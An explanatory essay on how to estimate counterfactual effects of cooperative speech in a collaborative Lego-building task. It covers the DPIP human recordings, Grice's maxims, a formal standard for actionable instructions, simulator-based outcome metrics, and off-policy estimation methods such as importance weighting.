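# Fixed human dialogue datasets, counterfactual evaluation of LLM communication, and simulators as a remedy

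## The question that a recorded conversation leaves open

Counterfactual evaluation of communication is the attempt to work out how a conversation would have gone if someone in it had spoken differently, for example more clearly or less truthfully. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) increasingly work in teams, with humans or with each other, so people who study them want to know which ways of talking help a team get its job done. They usually work from a fixed dataset of recorded conversations, but a recording can't show how people would have responded to something that was never said. Some researchers have therefore turned to simulators, which are programs in which language models play the speakers and the task changes in response to what they do. A simulator can run the same situation twice with one thing changed, although it shows how models respond rather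 than how people do.

One collaborative building task exists in both forms. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) describes the human version, DPIP. Four people sit around a table with large Lego blocks. Three of them, the Directors, each have a tablet with a picture of one side of a target structure, but they don't know which side. The fourth, the Builder, has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The target is three units wide, three deep and three layers high, with no gaps in its walls. The game ends when all three Directors agree that the structure matches their pictures. They can be wrong, and the group succeeds only if the structure does match.

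The researchers recorded nearly twenty hours of video from 33 groups and annotated ten of the groups in detail. Those ten sessions contain 3,112 utterances, 479 actions with blocks and 278 gestures. Group 7 took almost 54 minutes, while the other nine averaged about seven, and it was the only group that failed to build a structure matching all three views. It also produced 1,399 of the utterances, or 45% of the total.

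Most of the talk doesn't resemble a list of instructions. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reproduces thirty seconds from Group 3, nearly ten minutes into its session. The Builder asks "This green?", and a Director says yes, put it on top of the blue. The answer to "Right here?" is "No, no, no, no." The participants then discover that they disagree about colours: "The yellow that we have, for me it is showing green." The Builder cannot see any yellow. After some back and forth, a Director says only "The long." The Builder works out which block is yellow, then asks about another one: "Which one's this color? Green?" A different Director replies that the bottom one is green. The Builder then takes a small red block off the structure to get at the block beneath it, an action that took 23 turns to settle.

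VanderHoeven and colleagues read the end of this exchange as a repair. "The long" is accurate and tells the Builder something new, but it does not specify the colour of the bottom block. The Builder's question prompts another Director to supply it.

We can't tell from the video what would have happened if the first Director had said straight away which block was long and yellow and which was green, or if the Builder had guessed instead of asking. A clearer instruction might have saved twenty seconds or so, but the confusion also showed the group that one person's yellow was another person's green. Without it, that mismatch might have stayed hidden until it was harder to fix. Guessing might have led to a mistake, but the Builder might then have heard "no" within two seconds, which is quicker than asking.

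### One course of events per group

Group 3's conversation happened only one way, and each turn depended on the turns before it. The remark about the bottom block, for example, answers a question from the Builder. An analyst can edit the transcript so that the Director speaks clearly from the start, but then the Builder's question a few seconds later no longer makes sense, and neither does the answer. All the turns after the edit still come from the original conversation, in which the Director was unclear.

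Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, met this problem while testing a language model that they had trained to interject in group discussions and get people to re-examine their assumptions. They showed the model recorded dialogues up to a certain point and scored what it would have said there. The rest of each recording stayed the same whatever the model said. They could instead have had real people or another model continue the dialogue from each new interjection. They rejected this for their purposes because the dialogues diverge once two systems have made different interjections, and "no fair comparison is possible" at the next turn.

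This argument seems right for comparing single turns, since the two systems would now face different situations. It has less force against comparing whole conversations by how they end. If clearer speech helps a group, it does so by changing the rest of the conversation, so a comparison should measure that divergence. Nath and colleagues end their discussion by stressing the importance of live or counterfactual user studies, which suggests that they saw their own method as a stopgap.

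Recording all the alternatives, rather than the usual single path, is also impractical. *MultiTalk* (2021) goes further in this direction than most datasets. It has ten different replies to the same history at each recorded point in a dialogue, for a total of over 320,000 sentences in 120 branching trees. But it continues the dialogue from only some of those replies, because the number of paths grows too quickly. With ten replies per turn, five turns allow 100,000 conversations, and the 23 turns from Group 3 would allow $10^{23}$.

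### What it means to speak more cooperatively

"Clearer" is only one of the ways in which the Director might have done better. The standard vocabulary for the rest comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation generally expect each other to follow a cooperative principle: contribute what the shared purpose of the talk requires at that point. Under it Grice placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims. Davies (2000) lists them in full; in short, and with the Lego task in mind, they come to this:

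- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for. A Director who calls a green block yellow breaks this maxim, even if it was a slip of the tongue.
- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more. "The long" gives too little.
- Relation: be relevant. A Director whose own side is already finished, and who keeps issuing instructions about it anyway, is not being relevant.
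- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. "Put it next to the red one" is a poor instruction when there are two red ones.

Cooperativeness is how far a speaker's contributions are true, relevant, sufficient and clear for the shared purpose. A speaker can be cooperative without spelling everything out. In an example from Davies, one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The reply doesn't literally answer the question, but the listener assumes it is relevant and infers that the milk has run out and more is coming. How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener can work out, so two words that are enough for one Builder might be too few for another.

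The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence. Directors constantly face this choice, because each sees one side and the others want to know about the whole. "More cooperative" is therefore a rather imprecise way to describe a change. A Director who takes more risks to be informative follows one maxim more closely and another less closely, and so does a Director who says only what the tablet shows. VanderHoeven and colleagues address this by turning the maxims into formal conditions on what an utterance asserts.

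VanderHoeven and colleagues also use "flouting" more broadly than Grice did. For Grice, a speaker flouts a maxim openly, and the listener is meant to notice and look for a further meaning, as with irony. VanderHoeven and colleagues apply the word to any shortfall, including accidental ones, and attribute no intention to the language models. This is sensible in the Lego task because everyone wants the structure finished and has little reason to be ironic.

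### Three questions that sound alike

The question of whether cooperative speech helps can mean at least three different things, and recordings provide much better evidence for some than for others. Two terms help distinguish these meanings. A policy is a speaker's rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing what to say in a given situation. For example, one Director, when hurried, might say "the long" half the time and give a full description the other half. A trajectory is the whole course of one conversation, including its utterances, actions and outcome. Changing one speaker's policy can change everyone's part of the trajectory, because the others react.

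The third term, potential outcome, comes from the statistics of cause and effect and means the outcome that a particular group would reach under a particular condition. For group $i$, $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome if its Directors speak cooperatively, and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome if they do not. Each outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Any real group speaks in only one of these ways, so a video can show at most one of the two outcomes. The other is the outcome of a counterfactual trajectory, the course the conversation would have taken if the Directors had spoken the other way.

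The easiest thing to ask is what goes with cooperative speech: do groups that in fact talked this way succeed more often than groups that didn't? If $C$ marks whether a group spoke cooperatively, this is the difference

$$E[Y \mid C=1] - E[Y \mid C=0],$$

where $E$ stands for an average. Both terms describe groups as they were, so recordings can answer it, given enough of them. The ten annotated DPIP groups are not enough. Only one failed, so any comparison between success and failure comes down to Group 7 against the rest. Time taken varies more usefully, from under three minutes to over thirteen among the nine other groups.

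Group 7 also shows how such a comparison can mislead. It failed, and it produced seven times as many utterances as the average of the other groups because its session lasted longer. Its rate was about the same as theirs, roughly 26 utterances per minute against 27, so the totals alone could wrongly suggest that talking too much is bad for a group. Zhu and colleagues did find widespread confusion in this group about the task, the goals and the available information, which left its members with few beliefs in common. But we can't tell from the video whether the confusion made people speak unclearly or unclear speech caused the confusion.

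A more useful thing to ask is what making speech cooperative would cause, on average:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

This compares the same groups under both conditions, which is what somebody would want to know before training Directors or choosing a language model for the job. The result can differ a lot from the association. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) works through the problem for a crisis counselling service that people contact by text message. Even if counsellors who use more positive language have better conversations, sending more people to them might not help. A counsellor may sound positive because the person texting is friendly and easy to satisfy, and such a conversation would probably have gone well anyway. Cheerfulness might not even be appropriate for someone in serious difficulty.

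Some of this is the ordinary problem that different counsellors get different clients. Zhang and colleagues point out that conversation adds another problem, because partners continually shape each other's behaviour. In one of their examples, counsellors say "you're welcome" after somebody thanks them, and people tend to say thank you when they feel helped. The phrase will therefore turn up in good conversations, but this doesn't show that counsellors should say it more. Clarifying questions in the Lego task may create the opposite bias. Builders ask them when they are lost, so questions could be associated with slow progress even if each one speeds things up.

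The clean way to estimate an average effect is to run a randomised experiment in which the Directors in a randomly chosen half of the groups are coached to speak more cooperatively, and then compare the results. Randomisation ensures that who gets coached doesn't depend on how confused a group is. Zhang and colleagues note that such experiments are often infeasible in sensitive settings such as counselling, and that a complex way of talking is hard to specify as a treatment. The first obstacle mostly disappears with Lego, but the second remains, since a Director coached to be clear may also become slower or bossier.

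Then there is the question that the thirty seconds from Group 3 actually prompted, about what clearer speech would have changed in this very conversation:

$$Y_3(1) - Y_3(0).$$

Even a perfect experiment is not enough here. Suppose that 60% of groups with cooperative Directors succeed and 50% of the others do, with random assignment and so many groups that chance plays no role. The average effect is then ten percentage points. Cooperative speech could be rescuing one group in ten and harming none, but it could equally be rescuing half of all groups and ruining 40%, with the remaining 10% succeeding either way. Both would produce the same success rates. To say which sort of group Group 3 was, one has to know or assume something about how its members would have reacted to the other kind of Director, which cannot be learned from success rates alone.

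### Leaving the recordings, and what they are still for

VanderHoeven and colleagues, writing in July 2026, gave this limit as their reason for not working from the human recordings. They say the dataset is static, which makes it hard to assess questions such as "what if the participants spoke more/less cooperatively?", and they cite the 2025 work on interjections to show that this is a known difficulty with fixed interaction datasets. They therefore used a simulator of the same Lego task for language models, which Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy had presented in *CRAFT* in March 2026. All of these papers share an author, Nikhil Krishnaswamy, whose laboratory at Colorado State University also helped to collect the human data. The citations therefore show one research group reporting a difficulty with material it knows well, rather than several groups reaching the same view independently.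 But the difficulty doesn't depend on who reports it, because each group of participants had only one conversation.

Their wording leaves open whether they mean the average effect or the effect on a particular conversation. "Challenging" is about right for the average, since recordings can sometimes yield an estimate under further assumptions, but it understates the difficulty for Group 3 in particular. The simulator also changes who the question is about. Running the Lego game many times with language models as Directors can show how more cooperative speech affects teams of language models. This doesn't establish that it would have the same effect on four people at a table, and VanderHoeven and colleagues make no specific claims even about conversations between humans and models.

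Zhu and colleagues collected the recordings for a different purpose. They wanted to study how a group builds up common ground, the stock of beliefs that its members share, and whether a computer can follow that process. For part of this, the recordings contain the right answer. When the researchers gave language models the annotated speech, gestures and actions and asked what the structure looked like, they could check the replies against the blocks on the table. The small open model Qwen3-4B did best on the final structures of the nine successful groups, with an average overlap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, used in combination, scored 0.25.

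The recordings are most valuable as evidence of how people talk when each knows only part of what the group needs. They show that a Builder will ask three questions in a row before touching a block, that Directors answer one another's questions, and that much of the communication is pointing. They also include phrases such as "The long," which someone inventing the dialogue would probably not write. The evidence is firmer for speech than for gestures. Two annotators working independently agreed almost perfectly on what people said about the blocks (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on gestures was only about 0.50, mostly because one annotator would record a gesture that the other had not; on gestures both recorded, it was 0.85. The evidence also comes from a particular group of people. Those who filled in the survey were 23 years old on average, and fewer than half were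 native speakers of English, the language everyone had to use to describe the blocks.

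## Stating what is changed, what is held fixed and what is measured

The question "What if the participants had spoken more cooperatively?" needs to be more specific before anyone can test it. One researcher might rewrite a single vague instruction and count the seconds until the next correct block, while another might coach all three Directors to be accurate throughout and then look at the finished structure. Both could report that cooperative speech helps, even though they made different changes and measured different outcomes.

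Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe the effects that political scientists can study in experiments with chatbots. In their main example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a polite chatbot or a rude one. A therapist who gets the rude one soon calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The researcher has randomised the chatbot's instructions, but not how much rudeness each person met. Fresh and Shin therefore advise researchers to decide which effect they want to estimate before they design the study. Most of the effects they describe also apply to the Lego task.

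### One utterance or a whole way of speaking

The smallest possible change is to a single utterance. Take Group 3 just before a Director says "The long." Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far, $a$ for the Director's actual words, and $a'$ for a fuller version such as "the long one is yellow, and the one at the bottom is green." The effect of the substitution is

$$E[Y_i(h,a') - Y_i(h,a)],$$

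where $Y_i(h,a)$ is the outcome that group $i$ would reach if it had got as far as $h$ and then heard $a$. Everyone speaks freely afterwards, and the Director may go straight back to being terse. So this effect could be close to zero even if clear speech matters a great deal.

The alternative is to change the Director's policy, from the usual rule $\pi$ to a more cooperative one $\pi'$:

$$E[Y_i(\pi') - Y_i(\pi)].$$

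We can't get this by adding up the effects of many single substitutions, because under $\pi'$ the conversation soon reaches situations that would never have come up under $\pi$. A Director who always gave a block's position as well as its colour might have avoided the half-minute of confusion over yellow and green, in which case the best reply during that confusion would hardly matter. The researcher also has to say how many Directors change, because if only one of the three becomes clearer, the other two can still confuse the Builder.

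Someone choosing a language model to act as a Director wants to know the policy effect, while someone working out why a particular session went wrong probably wants to know the effect of an utterance. Fresh and Shin point out that the policy effect is easier to estimate, because an experimenter can assign policies at random, but that it combines the effects of everything the policy does.

### One maxim or all four

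A more cooperative policy could mean more truthful instructions, or fuller, more relevant or clearer ones. Let $Y_i(c_1,c_2,c_3,c_4)$ be the outcome if the Directors follow (1) or break (0) the maxims of Quality, Quantity, Relation and Manner, in that order. The effect of truthfulness alone, when the Directors already follow the other three maxims, is

$$E[Y_i(1,1,1,1) - Y_i(0,1,1,1)],$$

while the effect of full cooperativeness compared with none is

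$$E[Y_i(1,1,1,1) - Y_i(0,0,0,0)].$$

The four maxims give sixteen combinations, and the effects of the separate maxims need not add up to the effect of all four. Clarity probably helps when an instruction is true and may do harm when it is false, because a Builder will carry out a clear false instruction but might query a muddled one. So clarity has no single effect unless we specify how truthful the speech is.

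Changing one property of speech tends to change others, as with the coached Director who becomes clearer but bossier. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. If the games go better, the researcher knows that the new wording helped but not which of its properties helped.

Researchers don't agree on what the maxims measure. VanderHoeven and colleagues check Quality against the picture, by asking whether a Director's message has the right colour, size and layer. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, used the maxims to compare how language models answer subjective questions from Reddit, most of which have no single right answer. They count a reply as meeting Quality if it seems "stylistically genuine and reliable", whether or not it is factually correct. By that standard, a Director who confidently calls a green block yellow could satisfy Quality. Pawar and colleagues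 also found that some maxims are harder to score than others. When two people checked the scoring model's verdicts, they accepted 94% and 92% of those on Quality but only 51% and 73% of those on Relation.

### Whether the others may react

A changed instruction affects what everyone else does next, and a researcher can either count those reactions or exclude them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with a hospital case in which an AI suggests a treatment for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. If the patient would have done better had the AI suggested treatment E instead of treatment C, the reason could be that E is the better treatment, or that suggesting E would have alarmed the clinician into overriding the AI.

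In the Lego task it makes no sense to freeze everyone's actions. Only the Builder touches the blocks, so if the Builder's moves stay as they were, the structure comes out the same whatever the Directors say. It is more useful to leave the Builder free and ask about the other Directors. Let $O_i(a)$ stand for what they would go on to say after hearing $a$ (leaving out the history $h$ to keep the notation short). If all reactions count, the effect of the new utterance is

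$$E[Y_i(a',O_i(a')) - Y_i(a,O_i(a))].$$

If the other Directors stick to the words they would have used anyway, it is

$$E[Y_i(a',O_i(a)) - Y_i(a,O_i(a))].$$

Suppose $a'$ is a slip in which a Director calls a green corner block yellow. Another Director may see the same corner and object. The first expression includes that objection but the second does not, so the second overstates the harm the slip would do in a live group.

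Triantafyllou and colleagues are wary of this kind of freezing because the clinician would normally respond to an AI that responds in turn. They instead work out what the clinician would do if everyone reacted freely, then combine those actions with the AI's original ones. In the Lego task, this method would attribute the whole effect on the structure to the Builder, so it couldn't show how much the other Directors contributed.

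In *CRAFT*, Nath and colleagues instead fixed the Builder's policy. They tested 15 models as Directors and paired them all with the same Builder, GPT-4o-mini. The Builder's moves could still vary with the messages it received, so it is reasonable to attribute differences between teams to their Directors. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that this design doesn't show what would happen in teams whose Directors and Builders adapt to each other.

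### A formal standard for instructions

Whichever of these comparisons a researcher chooses, "cooperative" still needs a definition precise enough to apply to an utterance. VanderHoeven and colleagues offer one for situations that they call collaborative epistemic asymmetry, in which several parties share a goal, each knows a different part of it and nobody knows the whole. They compare three sets of simple facts, such as "a small green block is at the left end of the bottom layer":

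- $\varphi(d_i)$ contains what follows from Director $i$'s private information $d_i$, which here is the picture on the tablet.
- $\varphi(w_t)$ contains what is true of the board at turn $t$, which everyone can see.
- $\varphi(u)$ contains what the utterance $u$ asserts.

The facts in $\varphi(d_i)$ but not in $\varphi(w_t)$ make up the gap between the Director's picture and the board, written $G$ here. An utterance is fully actionable if it meets two conditions. The first is admissibility (Eq. 1):

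$$(\forall p\in\varphi(u),\ p\in\varphi(d_i)) \;\wedge\; (\varphi(u)\not\subseteq\varphi(w_t)).$$

In words, everything the Director says must agree with the picture, and at least some of it must not be on the board yet. The second condition is recoverability (Eq. 2):

$$\frac{|\varphi(d_i)\cap\varphi(u)|}{|G\cup\varphi(u)|}=1.$$

The top of the fraction counts the true things the Director said. The bottom counts everything the Director said plus everything in the gap. The ratio reaches 1 only if the Director said everything in the gap and nothing that isn't in the picture.

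Theorem 1 in VanderHoeven and colleagues' paper states that an utterance is fully actionable if and only if it follows all four of Grice's maxims. A false statement breaks the first half of Eq. 1 and an irrelevant one breaks the second half. Omissions, padding and ambiguity all lower the ratio in Eq. 2 (ambiguity because the extra readings count as extra content). The proof is short because the paper defines the maxims in nearly the same terms as the two conditions. For the same reason, it can't show that cooperative speech helps a team, which has to be tested by experiment.

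The theorem leads them to predict that moves should fail outright when an instruction is false or irrelevant, because there is no right move for the Builder to find. If the instruction is padded, incomplete or ambiguous, the right move can still be found, so the Builder should usually manage a move, but not always the correct one.

An instruction that leaves the Builder no right move does not necessarily lead to a failed move. In the simulator, a move fails when it is illegal, for example when a block would have nothing underneath it. If the Director falsely asks for a green block where the picture shows a yellow one, the Builder can easily place it, and the move is legal but wrong. Irrelevant instructions seem more likely to produce failed moves, since a Director who keeps asking for changes to a finished wall may be asking for a block where there is no room.

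### A worked example

Suppose a Director's picture contains just four facts, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and the block described by $q$ is already on the board. The gap is then $p$, $r$ and $s$.

| The Director says | Admissible? | Ratio in Eq. 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | yes | 1/3 |
| $p$ and $q$ | yes | 2/4 |
| $p$, $r$ and $s$ | yes | 3/3 |
| $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ | yes | 4/4 |
| $q$ | no | 1/4 |

Saying only $p$ is an ordinary instruction, like "put this block here". It scores 1/3 because the Director has left out $r$ and $s$. In the real task each Director sees a wall of nine squares, so if each square counts as one fact, a good first instruction on an empty board scores 1/9. Yet the Builder can place only one block per turn and has no immediate use for the other eight facts. VanderHoeven and colleagues recognise this in another of their tests, where they treat extra colour words as a sign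 of *too much* information because an instruction is supposed to trigger a single move. A Director who mentions three blocks therefore scores better on Eq. 2 and worse on that test.

It is also odd that repeating $q$, which everyone can already see, raises the score from 1/3 to 1/2. In general, a Director who states $k$ of the $n$ facts in the gap and repeats $m$ settled ones scores $(k+m)/(n+m)$, so stating $p$ and ten settled facts scores 11/13, or about 0.85. There is no obvious reason to give credit for repeating settled facts, though there is a good reason not to penalise it. Mentioning "next to the red one that's already there" helps a Builder find the place, and VanderHoeven and colleagues deliberately allow for this.

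In an appendix they refine the definition by removing from the gap whatever Directors have said in earlier turns. On the first turn this changes nothing, and the scores are still 1/3 and 2/4. If the Director then says $r$ on the second turn and $s$ on the third, those instructions score 1/2 and 1, although they are equally good and differ only in their order. If the Director instead lists $p$, $r$ and $s$ at the start, the gap is empty from then on and each later reminder about a single missing block scores 1. Treating the gap as empty assumes that the Builder remembers the list, which is risky because Nath and colleagues describe their own games in *CRAFT* as showing the Builder only the current turn's messages. The refined definition also still gives credit for settled facts, since saying $q$ along with $r$ on the second turn raises the score from 1/2 to 2/3.

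The equations also don't capture the mild harm that padding is supposed to do. If a Director adds an unnecessary detail that isn't in the picture, the whole utterance fails Eq. 1, just as a false one would. If the detail is in the picture and already on the board, the ratio in Eq. 2 rises or stays the same. An ambiguous utterance also fails Eq. 1 if its second reading doesn't match the picture. Taken literally, the equations let an utterance satisfy Eq. 1 and still lower Eq. 2 only by leaving things out.

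VanderHoeven and colleagues state the admissibility condition more loosely in words than in their formula. In words, an instruction needs at least one fact that is both true to the picture and not yet on the board. This restores a difference between falsehood and padding, but it also admits a mostly false instruction if one part of it is true and new.

A standard based on the next move would avoid most of this. Nath and colleagues used a similar standard in *CRAFT*, where a language model judged whether the Directors' messages together were enough to identify at least one correct move. An ordinary one-block instruction can pass that test, and repeating settled facts does not help to pass it.

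### What a listener can recover

To allow for differences between listeners, VanderHoeven and colleagues write $\kappa$ for a listener's capacity to draw inferences and $\delta_\kappa(u)$ for the content that listener gets from $u$. Their Corollary 1 is that $\delta_\kappa(u)$ approaches $\varphi(u)$ as $\kappa$ grows without limit, so a sufficiently capable listener recovers the meaning despite noise and competing readings. Greater capacity helps with padding and ambiguity because the useful content is present in the instruction. If the instruction is false, a Builder who understands it perfectly learns only which wrong block the Director has in mind. VanderHoeven and colleagues count any correct move the Builder then makes as a coincidence.

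They expect capacity to help with omissions too, but the corollary doesn't quite support this. It describes a listener who gets closer to what the Director said, which doesn't include what the Director left out. A Builder who correctly fills in a missing colour must be using some other source of knowledge.

The Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of how listeners work out what speakers mean, has a separate place for such knowledge. As *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) sets it out (with $m$ here for the meaning),

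$$L(m\mid u)\propto S(u\mid m)\,P(m).$$

Here $L$ is how likely the listener thinks it is that the speaker means $m$, $S$ is how likely a speaker who meant $m$ would be to say $u$, and $P$ is how likely $m$ seemed beforehand. Suppose that "the long" fits two blocks equally well. Even if two Builders are equally good at reasoning, one with no prior expectation is left at 50–50, while one who was already 90% sure that the yellow block came next is still 90% sure and can act.

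The effect of cooperative speech is therefore always relative to a particular kind of Builder $b$:

$$E[Y_i(\pi',b) - Y_i(\pi,b)].$$

It could be large for a Builder who takes everything literally and small for one who can fill in the gaps. The claim about false instructions also doesn't carry over directly to a whole team, because Theorem 1 covers one utterance at a time, while a Builder may hear several Directors and can notice when they contradict each other.

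### What counts as a better outcome

The human groups succeeded if they matched all three pictures. Nine of the ten annotated groups did, which leaves little room for cooperative speech to make a difference. In the simulator, success is hard to reach because games last 20 turns with one move each, while the targets fill 21 to 25 places. A team starting from an empty board can finish only if it uses enough large blocks, which fill two places each, and wastes very few moves.

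VanderHoeven and colleagues therefore report completion, the share of the target that is correctly in place:

$$\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{k}\mathbf{1}\big[S_t(c)[k]=S^*(c)[k]\big]}{\sum_{c}|S^*(c)|}.$$

Here $c$ runs over the nine positions on the grid and $k$ over the layers that the target has at each position. $S_t$ is the board, $S^*$ is the target, and the bracket equals 1 when the two have the same block in the same layer. Because some games begin with part of the structure already built, the main results give the change in completion since the start.

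Completion is objective and easy to interpret, but it ignores some errors and gives no credit for some partial successes. Surplus blocks on top of a finished stack do not lower the score. A stack that should be green, blue and red from the bottom up, but lacks the green block, scores zero out of three, although two of its blocks are right and in the right order. Completion also differs from the human standard of success. By the coordinates in VanderHoeven and colleagues' appendix, two positions that together hold up to four blocks are in no Director's view, although the accompanying text assigns them to one of the Directors. If the coordinates are right, a team could match all three pictures and still have a completion of only 84%.

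For judging individual turns they use a correctness score from 0 to 6. A failed move gets 0 and a request for clarification gets 1. A legal move gets 2, plus up to one point for each of the following:

- it places or removes the right block according to the target;
- it does so according to the Director's own view;
- every block now on the board is correct;
- the Directors' messages agree on the move, in the opinion of a language model acting as judge.

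This score captures more of what happens in a turn, but it gives a legal but wrong move at least 2 points, more than a question that might have prevented it. A Builder who asks three questions before touching a block, as the one in Group 3 did, would score lower than one who guesses. To avoid punishing a team repeatedly for an old mistake, VanderHoeven and colleagues also award $1-0.5^{p-1}$ of the point for an error-free board when the board has contained an uncorrected error for $p$ turns. This is 0 after one turn, 0.5 after two and 0.875 after four, so a team gains by leaving the error uncorrected.

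The point for agreement depends partly on the speech whose effect the researcher wants to measure. If more cooperative Directors agree with each other more, their score goes up even when the blocks are no better. VanderHoeven and colleagues also instruct the judge to read each Director's private reasoning and report what the Directors really believe. People leave no record of their private reasoning, so nobody could calculate quite the same score for the human recordings.

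An average of these scores can rise for different reasons. Across all the experiments, 23% of moves scored between 0 and 1 when GPT-4.1-mini was the Builder, against 9% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. But the share in the top band, from 5 to 6, was almost the same for both, at 24.7% and 25.8%, so the newer model mostly had fewer failures and more middling moves.

After success, people at a table might care most about time, which turns measure poorly because a three-word instruction and a long speech each count as one turn. In VanderHoeven and colleagues' games, one Director's message ran to 601 words, which would take about four minutes to say aloud. Such padding would seriously annoy a human group, but in the simulator it matters only if it confuses the Builder.

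Finally, a researcher might care about what the group comes to believe. Zhu and colleagues had annotators mark whether each speaker accepted, doubted or rejected each statement about the blocks, and they counted a statement as common ground once at least two people accepted it. But people can share a false belief, so in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy report the number of shared beliefs, that number with a deduction for errors, and the percentage of shared beliefs that are wrong. A group can do well on the plain count by agreeing on many false statements, and on the percentage by agreeing on very little, since a single shared belief, if true, gives an error rate of zero.

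One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), language models came into conflict less when they could talk to each other but did worse at the task, because much of what they said was made up. In *CRAFT*, Nath and colleagues found that proprietary models scored higher than open ones on message quality (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams made less progress on the structure (0.39 against 0.53). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that better messages make a team do worse. But a study that measured only message quality would have ranked the less successful teams higher.

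## Estimating the answer from recordings alone

The great advantage of recordings over any simulator is that nobody had to guess how people behave. Recordings may also be the only data researchers can get in settings such as crisis counselling, where experiments are often infeasible. The service that Zhang and colleagues studied had more than a million conversations on file.

Statisticians have also worked for decades on off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would do from data produced by another. In the Lego task, the recorded Directors followed their usual policy $\pi$, and we want to know how often groups would succeed if the Directors followed a more cooperative policy $\pi'$.

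### Three ways to use the recordings

The simplest method is to count some conversations more than others. Suppose that in each of 400 recorded groups, the Director made a single choice between a clear instruction and a vague one. The Director was clear in 240 groups, of which 186 succeeded, and vague in the other 160, of which 74 succeeded. So Directors were clear 60% of the time, and 65% of all groups succeeded. To estimate the success rate if Directors were clear 95% of the time, an analyst gives each clear group a weight of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, and each vague group a weight of 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. The weighted success rate is 76%.

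In a conversation with $T$ turns, each turn contributes a ratio of this kind, and the weight of the whole conversation is their product:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_{it}\mid h_{it})}{\pi(a_{it}\mid h_{it})}.$$

Here $a_{it}$ is what the Director of group $i$ said at turn $t$, and $h_{it}$ is everything that happened before it. The estimate is the average of $w_iY_i$ over the recorded groups. This method, known as importance sampling, is useful because the analyst doesn't need to know how Builders react. The probability of a conversation depends on the Director's choices and on everyone else's reactions, but the reactions have the same probabilities under both policies, so these probabilities cancel in $w_i$.

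A second method is to learn a value function, $Q(h,a)$, which is the chance that a group succeeds if the Director says $a$ after history $h$ and follows the new policy from then on. At the last turn, this is just how often groups succeeded after such an instruction. For earlier turns, the analyst works backwards:

$$Q(h_t,a_t)=E\big[Q(h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],\qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi'.$$

The average is over the reactions people had in the recordings, and $a_{t+1}$ is what the new policy would say next. This method makes better use of mixed conversations. If a Director started vaguely and ended clearly, importance sampling gives the conversation almost no weight, but here its second half still helps to estimate the value of ending clearly. However, no two groups have quite the same history, so the analyst has to trust a program to generalise from one history to another.

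The third method is to train a model on the recordings to respond as Builders do, then have the new Director talk to it. This model is already a simulator. It differs from CRAFT mainly in that its Builder is learned from the recordings, while CRAFT's is a general-purpose language model. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, call this method self-play evaluation and warn that its errors accumulate, since each unrealistic reply affects everything after it.

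Analysts can also combine the methods in a doubly robust estimator, which uses the weights to correct a fitted prediction of the outcome. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the prediction or the weights are right.

### When something else explains both speech and success

The estimate of 76% assumes that the clear groups and the vague groups were otherwise alike. Suppose that half of the 400 groups actually had an easy target and half had a hard one:

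| Target | Instruction | Groups | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | clear | 180 | 162 |
| easy | vague | 20 | 18 |
| hard | clear | 60 | 24 |
| hard | vague | 140 | 56 |

The totals are the same as before, but clarity made no difference. Whether the Director was clear or vague, groups succeeded 90% of the time with an easy target and 40% with a hard one. Directors were vaguer when the target was hard. The correct estimate for the new policy is therefore 65%, the same as for the old one. An analyst who knows which target each group had can get exactly 65% by calculating the weights separately for easy and hard targets. Without that information, the estimate would still be 76% even with four million groups.

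Researchers can account for the target because they know which one they gave each group, but a partner's confusion is harder to account for. A Director might become vague because the Builder looks lost, which a transcript doesn't show. Vague speech may also cause the confusion, as with Group 7. Comparing only groups that ended up equally confused removes part of the effect of clear speech, because clear speech may help by preventing confusion. Weighting turn by turn avoids that mistake, but only if the recorded history shows how confused people were at each point.

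Fresh and Shin call the general condition sequential history ignorability. It requires that, among conversations with the same history, the speaker's next message be unrelated to how well things would have turned out anyway. They think this is unlikely to hold in practice, because the text may not show how engaged or receptive somebody is.

That objection is strong when the speaker is a person but much weaker when it is a language model. A model generates its words from its input and some random numbers. If the log contains the whole input, a user's mood can influence the model's next message only through text that the analyst can also read, so the condition holds automatically. Fresh and Shin don't make this exception, although it seems to follow from their setup, in which a chatbot's policy turns the conversation so far into the next message.

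Even then, comparisons between models can go wrong if users choose which model to talk to. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that the same characteristics can affect both a user's choice of model and their opinion of its answers. It proves that a small randomised experiment together with a simulator is enough to recover the models' true values, in which case the logs only make the estimates more precise.

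### What a million counselling conversations could show

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how people talk from the effect of whom they talk to. They took the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors and looked at whether the person texting rated the conversation as helpful, and whether it came to a proper close or the person stopped replying.

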